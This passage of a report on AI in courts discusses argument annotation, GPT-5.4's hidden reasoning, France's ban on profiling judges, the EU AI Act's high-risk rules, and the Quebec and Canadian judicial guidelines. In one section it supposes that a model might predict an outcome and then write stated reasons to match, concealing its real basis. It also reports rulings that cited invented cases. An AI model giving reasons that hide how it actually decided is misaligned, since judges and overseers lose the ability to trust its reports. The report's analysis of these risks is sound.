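| Place in the legal system | 0.35, 0.42 | 34.8 |
| Practical consequences | 0.20, 0.21 | 46.9 |

People agreed almost perfectly on where a court relied on earlier cases or scholarship, which usually come with a citation. They agreed least on arguments about practical consequences. The burden on prison staff in *Tergek* is such an argument, so a reviewing tool could have difficulty even noticing that a draft lacks one. Clearer definitions, more examples and flowcharts helped only a little, and the researchers think the legal concepts themselves are imprecise. Legal experts also considered about half of the model's mistakes on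 practical consequences reasonable.

The labels showed what kinds of argument the courts used, which a record of winners and losers would not. Earlier cases made up 37% of all arguments and the wording of the law only 6%, which does not fit the courts' reputation for sticking to the text. But when the annotators assessed whole decisions, they classed 64% of those from the Supreme Court as formalistic. As Koref and colleagues note, one decisive principle can outweigh many passing references to a statute. A tool that only counts types of argument could show a judge which types a draft contains, but not whether the arguments are any good.

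### Stated reasons and hidden ones

A grader can assess only the reasons a model discloses. GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning before each answer averaged about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens, depending on the prompt, while its answers averaged 960 to 1,340. OpenAI does not release the hidden text. It may provide a short summary, but under the plain prompt the summary was empty in half the cases. The Copenhagen researchers therefore graded only the final assessment, and they compare the hidden part to a student's notes or a court's private deliberations.

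This is a sensible way to grade an argument, but it cannot show how the model reached its answer. GPT-5.4 might have predicted a violation in *Tergek* because the Court usually finds one, then written reasons to match, and the text would look the same. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant influenced the human judges' rulings, but they likewise never mentioned it in their stated reasons.

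Researchers could test whether a stated reason affected the prediction by changing one fact at a time. For example, they could add to the case description given to GPT-5.4 that prison staff had read all 61 pages and found coded messages. If the model still predicted a violation, its stated reason that nobody had examined the pages could not have been decisive. A changed prediction would be some evidence that the reason mattered.

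A model's hidden process matters less when the model only points out problems in a judge's draft. If it flags that the draft ignores paragraph 23, the judge can read the paragraph and decide whether the objection is sound without knowing how the model arrived at it. But if the model flags no problems, the judge has nothing to check and cannot tell whether it took paragraph 23 into account.

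## What France, the European Union and Quebec permit

Researchers mostly classify legal AI by what it does, such as predicting, drafting or checking. Three sets of rules use different criteria. A 2019 French law restricts the use of judges' names to study how they decide. The European Union's AI Act regulates systems mainly according to who uses them and for what purpose. Under guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted in 2026, what is permitted depends on how close a task comes to judging.

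### The French ban on profiling judges

France decided in the 2010s to put its court decisions online free of charge. *Amendement n° CL914* (Avia, 2018), by the member of parliament in charge of the bill, removed the names of the parties and of third parties such as witnesses from the published decisions. Judges' names stay in unless disclosing them would threaten someone's safety or privacy.

Article 33 of Law 2019-222 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks if the purpose or effect is to "evaluate, analyse, compare or predict" their real or supposed professional practices. The French word *magistrats* covers prosecutors as well as judges. The wording came from an amendment by the governing party, published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

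A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale confirms that a breach is a criminal offence. Article 33 applies the Penal Code's penalties for unlawful data collection, so an individual faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. A company can be fined five times as much, and the data protection authority can impose its own sanctions.

The law does not ban outcome prediction. If Anna Reid had worked in Lyon, her lawyer could still use a forecast based on the facts of her claim and on how French courts had ruled in similar cases, but the forecast could not take into account that a particular judge upholds few such claims. The American model built by Lera and colleagues used each judge's past record, which a French version would have to leave out. The ban has no exception for research, so a French researcher could not safely use names from published rulings to repeat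 Wu's study of Beijing judges.

*Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* recounts how the ban came about. It was written under the name pommedeterresautee by the developer of SupraLegem, a tool for analysing French court decisions. According to this account, an official inquiry into open court data heard from judges who disagreed about where to set limits. It concluded that the main danger was the profiling and scoring of individual judges. Litigants might use profiles to steer their cases towards a favourable court (forum shopping), and campaigners might target particular judges. People might also lose trust in the courts if they came to think the result depended on the judge.

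The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, accepted similar reasons in decision 2019-778 DC of March 2019. It found that parliament wanted to prevent profiles that could lead to pressure on judges or to forum shopping, either of which could distort how the courts work. It rejected the complaints that the ban treated litigants unequally and upset the balance between the sides in a case.

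Profiles can also be wrong, a problem the Council did not need to consider. Suppose two judges each hear 100 dismissal claims, and both uphold half of the strong claims and a tenth of the weak ones. One judge happens to get 80 strong claims and 20 weak ones, and upholds 42 (40 + 2). The other gets 20 strong claims and 80 weak ones, and upholds 18 (10 + 8). A website publishing these rates would make the second judge look hostile to workers.

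### What the ban costs in transparency

Some members of parliament defended the public's right to know who had judged a case. In November 2018, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) pointed out in *Amendement n° CL721* that no European country concealed its judges' names and that French law guarantees public proceedings. Their amendment, which lapsed, would have kept the names visible but prohibited their reuse.

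That combination is close to what became law. A reader can see who signed a single ruling and criticise it, but unfairness often shows only when judges are compared, for example if one rejects nearly every asylum claim while colleagues who hear similar claims accept a third of them. The ban makes this comparison a crime when it relies on the names in published rulings, so it blocks one of the better uses of prediction, finding out whether judges treat people differently.

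The ban may also favour litigants who are often in court. A large employer's lawyers know from experience which judges are strict, and the ban doesn't take that knowledge away. Reid's lawyer might have learned the same thing from public data. The Council's answer on equality is correct in that the ban applies to everyone, but this difference remains in practice.

A narrower law could have kept most of the protection for judges. Parliament could have let approved researchers compare judges under conditions that prevented them from publishing names, as statistical offices do with tax and medical records. Researchers could then have reported that judges in one court differ too much without revealing the names that forum shopping and personal attacks require.

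### What a model of one judge adds

Researchers can study how individual judges affect rulings without publishing names, as the French legal scholar Zambrano (2025) did in *The Judge Variable*. The paper tests whether the judge's identity helps predict where children will live after their parents separate. It covers 18,937 rulings that French appeal courts issued in 10,306 cases between 2007 and 2017. Children lived mainly with the mother in 67.3% of the rulings and with the father in 22.3%, and the parents shared custody in 10.5%.

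Zambrano chose this subject because the law leaves judges so much freedom. The Civil Code lists factors they may consider, such as earlier arrangements, the child's wishes and violence between the parents, but does not rank them. French courts decide about 100,000 such disputes a year.

The experiment compared two kinds of model:

1. Language models extracted facts from each decision in a structured form.
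2. A "generalist" model learned to predict the result from the rulings of many judges, as if they were interchangeable.
3. "Specialist" models each learned from the past rulings of one judge.
4. Zambrano tested the models on new cases from the same judge or group, and on cases from the others.

The specialists consistently did better than the generalist, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The best specialist reached an F1-score of 92.85 out of 100, compared with 82.63 for the generalist. (Always answering "mother" would score about 27 on macro-F1, or 54 if each outcome counted in proportion to its frequency.) If every judge applied the law in the same way, the generalist should have done better because of its extra examples. A specialist's patterns also did not carry over to other judges. Zambrano concludes that judges have stable habits of their own and that the results support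 legal realism.

The ten-point gap is the largest advantage, since it compares the generalist with the best specialist. Part of it may also have little to do with judges' personal views. Mothers got custody in 72.9% of the rulings from Paris but only 62.6% of those from Caen, perhaps because families, housing and working hours differ. A model trained on one judge's cases also learns about the area where that judge works. Comparing judges in the same court, with cases assigned at random, would separate the effect of judges' views from that of local differences.

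The facts also came from finished decisions. If a judge regularly mentions a father's long working hours before ruling for the mother, the specialist can use that as a clue, but the clue exists only because the judge had already decided. Each judge's writing habits would then make that judge easier to predict, even if all judges would have ruled the same way. French appeal courts also normally sit in panels and keep their votes secret, so a pattern attributed to one judge may come from several. The result is good evidence that rulings differ between judges in ways a model can learn, but weaker evidence about why they differ.

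To comply with French law, Zambrano replaced judges' names with pseudonyms. Parents can learn from the study that the judge may matter, but not what to expect from their own judge. But pseudonyms do not clearly exempt a study from the ban. Someone has to use the names to sort rulings by judge, and the effect is still to analyse and predict what each judge does. Zambrano's best defence is that the analysis itself contains no identity data.

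### Europe's rules depend on the user

The AI Act also applies in France, and it has no specific rule about judges' names. It places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 8(a) of the annex, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), covers systems that help courts and other judicial authorities to research a case, interpret its facts and the relevant law, and work out how that law applies. This includes systems that someone else uses on a court's behalf, as well as similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court.

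Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the reasons. Biased, mistaken or opaque systems could harm the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. The recital excludes purely administrative work that does not affect individual cases, such as removing names from judgments.

High-risk systems are allowed, but their developers have to manage the risks, check their data, keep records and design the systems so that people can supervise them. Article 14 names automation bias and requires developers to help supervisors stay aware of it.

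A forecast that Reid or her lawyer buys falls outside point 8(a), because neither of them is a judicial authority or works for one. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that draft guidelines from the European Commission confirm this for lawyers' systems. If the tribunal ran the same program on the same documents to help it decide, the program would be high-risk.

This ranking differs from the claim that prediction carries more ethical risk than support for legal professionals. The Act classifies an AI research tool for a judge as high-risk, but not a program that tells Reid she has a 30% chance of winning. A drafting tool is also high-risk when a court uses it. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and submissions, finds the applicable law and writes all or part of a judgment.

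There is a good argument for ranking the risks this way, because a court's decision binds people who had no say in which software it uses, while Reid can ignore a forecast or ask for a second opinion. Valvoda and colleagues make a similar distinction when they prefer automation for lawyers.

However, point 8(a) does not protect the users who are least able to judge a forecast. A forecasting service that leads workers to abandon good claims falls outside the point because no judicial authority has used AI. Other laws, such as those on misleading advertising, might help a worker who bought a bad forecast, but they do not require the developer to test the service first.

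A system's classification can also change, because it depends on the purpose for which the developer offers it. Under Article 25, an organisation that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can become subject to the developer's duties. A court that set up an ordinary chatbot to analyse case files might therefore become responsible for its documentation and testing, work that few courts are equipped to do.

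None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

### Could a reasoning reviewer be exempt?

A tool that checks a judge's draft seems to fit point 8(a), since it helps a court interpret facts and law. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also do at least one of four things:

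- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect decision-making patterns or deviations from earlier ones, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment.

The exemption for improving completed work seems to fit reasoning review, because the judge has already written the draft. But the Act's own example, in Recital 53, is more modest: software that improves the language of an existing document. Three possible remarks on the draft in Reid's case show where the exemption becomes hard to apply. The software might correct a spelling mistake, point out that a quotation does not match its source, or warn that no evidence supports the date of the company's decision to dismiss her.

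The spelling correction is plainly exempt, and the remark about the quotation probably is if the ruling doesn't depend on it. The warning about the date could make the judge change the result, and the exemption doesn't cover material influence on the outcome, so a reviewer that catches more serious errors is harder to exempt. It is also doubtful that the human activity is complete while the judge can still rewrite the draft. The Act lists legal research tools as high-risk even though judges are free to reject the research, so a developer would have a weak argument in saying that the judge can reject the warning.

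Recital 53 illustrates the exemption for detecting deviations with software that reviews a teacher's past marks and flags any that depart from the teacher's usual pattern. This closely resembles a Chinese sentencing alert. If a court used such software months after its decisions to study its own consistency, the developer would have a good case for an exemption. But an alert that a judge must answer before signing a decision has much more influence on the outcome.

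Schlegel's proposal to check a draft against the court's own past opinions lies between the two. The check is meant to find departures from earlier decisions, but it works by researching the law, which is the core of point 8(a).

A system that profiles people loses the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including their performance at work. Software that compares a judge's draft with that judge's record could meet this definition, and in France it might also breach Article 33. Software that compares the draft only with the case file and the law avoids both problems.

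Similar distinctions apply to the Default Assistant, the tool Stanford designed for debt cases in Los Angeles. In a European court, checking whether a complaint contains a date would be a narrow procedural task. Judging whether sworn records prove the date comes much closer to interpreting facts, and marking every item "satisfied" can decide the case, so a developer would struggle to exempt the whole tool.

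These answers are uncertain because the Commission's guidance on the exemptions, due in February 2026, appeared only in May and is still a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Developers must therefore make the first assessment alone. The law firm CMS, in *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines*, lists self-assessment, registration and monitoring among the duties of those who rely on an exemption. For the developer of a tool that reviews draft judgments, accepting the high-risk label may be safer than arguing that the tool hardly influences anyone.

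### An incident in Quebec

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a judgment of the Quebec Superior Court cited case law that did not exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes a commercial fraud case in which the court ordered payment of more than $120 million. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment relies on invented decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, but the judges who withdrew two US orders in 2025 admitted that their staff had used it.

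According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on non-existent cases and scholarship, apparently generated by AI, which had undermined the integrity of the process.

According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), the reported judgment made the province's judges see rules for AI as urgent. On 4 September the province's courts, from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal, published joint guidelines. In their press release, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four chief judges said that generative AI could not do the work of judging, "even in part". The guidelines are recommendations and contain no penalties.

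### What Quebec's judges may ask a model to do

*Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, from the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, advises judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, weighing evidence or determining the outcome. They should not use it to write any analysis or justification in their reasons. Judges remain responsible for every error and cannot blame the software.

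Some uses are acceptable under strict conditions. A judge may have a model correct, rephrase or translate the judge's own writing, but the guidelines expressly exclude draft judgments. Other possible uses are administrative work, a chronology of facts the judge has already identified, a purely descriptive summary, and a search for information in a specific document. The judge must check everything against the source and keep confidential or identifying information out of the tool.

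The main distinction is between describing and selecting. In Reid's case, the judge could use a model to summarise what the supervisor wrote in an email, and in what order, but only after removing the names and any confidential details. The judge could not use it to decide which sentence mattered or whether the supervisor was credible.

That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Every summary leaves something out, and choosing what to omit means judging what matters. If the email mentions the forklift once in passing, a summary that omits the remark could hide the best evidence that the company knew about Reid's report. The guidelines therefore require the judge to return to the original. This removes much of the time saved, and the guidelines state that checking can cancel out the apparent gain in efficiency.

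### No room for reasoning review, for now

Several of these limits apply to reasoning review. The guidelines advise judges not to give a model their draft judgments or their notes on a current case, so a reviewing model would have nothing to review. They also rule out using AI to interpret disputed facts or the relevance of facts. A model's objection that the draft ignores the lateness records would break the second rule, since it assumes that those records are relevant.

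An annex of self-assessment questions goes further and advises against using AI if the judge instructs the model to assess "credibility or coherence". Looking for unsupported steps in an argument tests its coherence. The annex is optional and has no legal force, but it shows how the courts expect judges to read the main text.

Another question in the same annex is whether judges formulated their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This supports the principle behind reasoning review, that judges should think first. The courts clearly take anchoring seriously, yet they apply this principle to a summary or a chronology and do not let a model test an analysis the judge has already completed.

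The guidelines give two reasons for this caution. The first is that draft judgments are secret and the courts have no approved, secure tool of their own. A system that ran entirely on the courts' computers could solve that problem. The second is the principle that generative AI cannot be a source of legal reasoning. Better technology would not change that principle, so the courts would still have to decide whether raising an objection counts as reasoning.

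The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial from December 2025 to March 2026 in which 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of the court's bench, used AI agents in their work. The court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) explains that several judges had already been using such tools on their own, without supervision. A strict rule can lead judges to hide their use of AI if they find the tools helpful and have no approved alternative. The guidelines are due for periodic review, and they accept that specialised tools could one day support the courts.

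Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the ban on delegating decisions but thinks Quebec's guidelines leave judges with almost nothing they can use. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he objects that limiting AI to neutral summaries "ignores AI's strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies". This is the best argument for allowing AI review, though models do it unevenly, raising false alarms and missing errors in finished judgments.

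Some checking remains possible. A judge can search a specific document for a quotation, provided identifying details have been removed, and then read the passage. The guidelines cover only generative AI, so they do not apply to an ordinary program that looks up every cited case in a legal database, which would be enough to catch an invented decision. The parties are also free to review a published judgment with any tools they like, as the defence did in the South Korean drunk-driving case.

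### A second set of Canadian guidelines

Many of the same judges received different advice six weeks later. Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, reports that the Canadian Judicial Council published new guidelines on 20 October for federally appointed judges, who include those of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal. The Council sorts uses into three groups:

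| Permitted | Limited, with independent verification | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative and writing help, organising documents, chronologies of undisputed facts, summaries that the judge then checks, improving the form of a text the judge wrote | Spotting inconsistencies in evidence, identifying ranges of sentences or damages, translating preliminary reasons | Putting court documents into tools outside the court's control, settling questions of law or fact, assessing credibility, exercising discretion, deciding guilt or sentence |

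The Council therefore allows judges to use AI, with care, to search for inconsistencies, which Quebec's annex discourages. Under the Council's guidance, a Superior Court judge with a secure tool could ask it whether the supervisor's testimony about the date conflicts with the email, but under the joint Quebec guidelines the judge should not. Since both documents are guidance, a cautious judge would follow the stricter one, though colleagues might reasonably do otherwise.

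Even the Council's version does not extend to full reasoning review. Finding two conflicting statements is a check on the evidence, but telling the judge that the draft relies on the wrong one comes close to settling a question of fact, which the Council prohibits. A reviewer might stay within the limits by pointing to both passages and leaving the judge to decide what follows from them.

The Council also considers that individual judges generally need not disclose their use of AI, although courts should be open about the systems they use. Allowing judges not to disclose protects the privacy of their deliberations, but Reid might never learn that a model had flagged a conflict in the evidence, or had missed one.

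The table below applies the three main sets of rules to the uses that researchers distinguish. French courts must comply with both the AI Act and Article 33.

| Use | France: Article 33 | European Union: AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Quebec: joint guidelines for judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Allowed, unless it uses judges' identity data to predict how they will decide | Outside point 8(a) for litigants and their lawyers; high-risk if it helps a court decide | Judges should not use generative AI to determine an outcome; litigants and lawyers not covered |
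| Drafting a ruling | Not restricted, unless the system uses identity data to imitate particular judges | High-risk when a court uses it | Not recommended for reasons; descriptive passages possible if the judge verifies and adopts them |
| Requirement check | Not restricted | Probably exempt for a simple formality; probably high-risk if it assesses evidence | A search for stated information possible; assessing whether the evidence is sufficient not recommended |
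| Reasoning review | Not restricted, unless it uses identity data to compare judges with their past rulings | Probably high-risk if it can change the result; checks of language or quotations may be exempt | Not recommended, and judges should not give drafts to a model |
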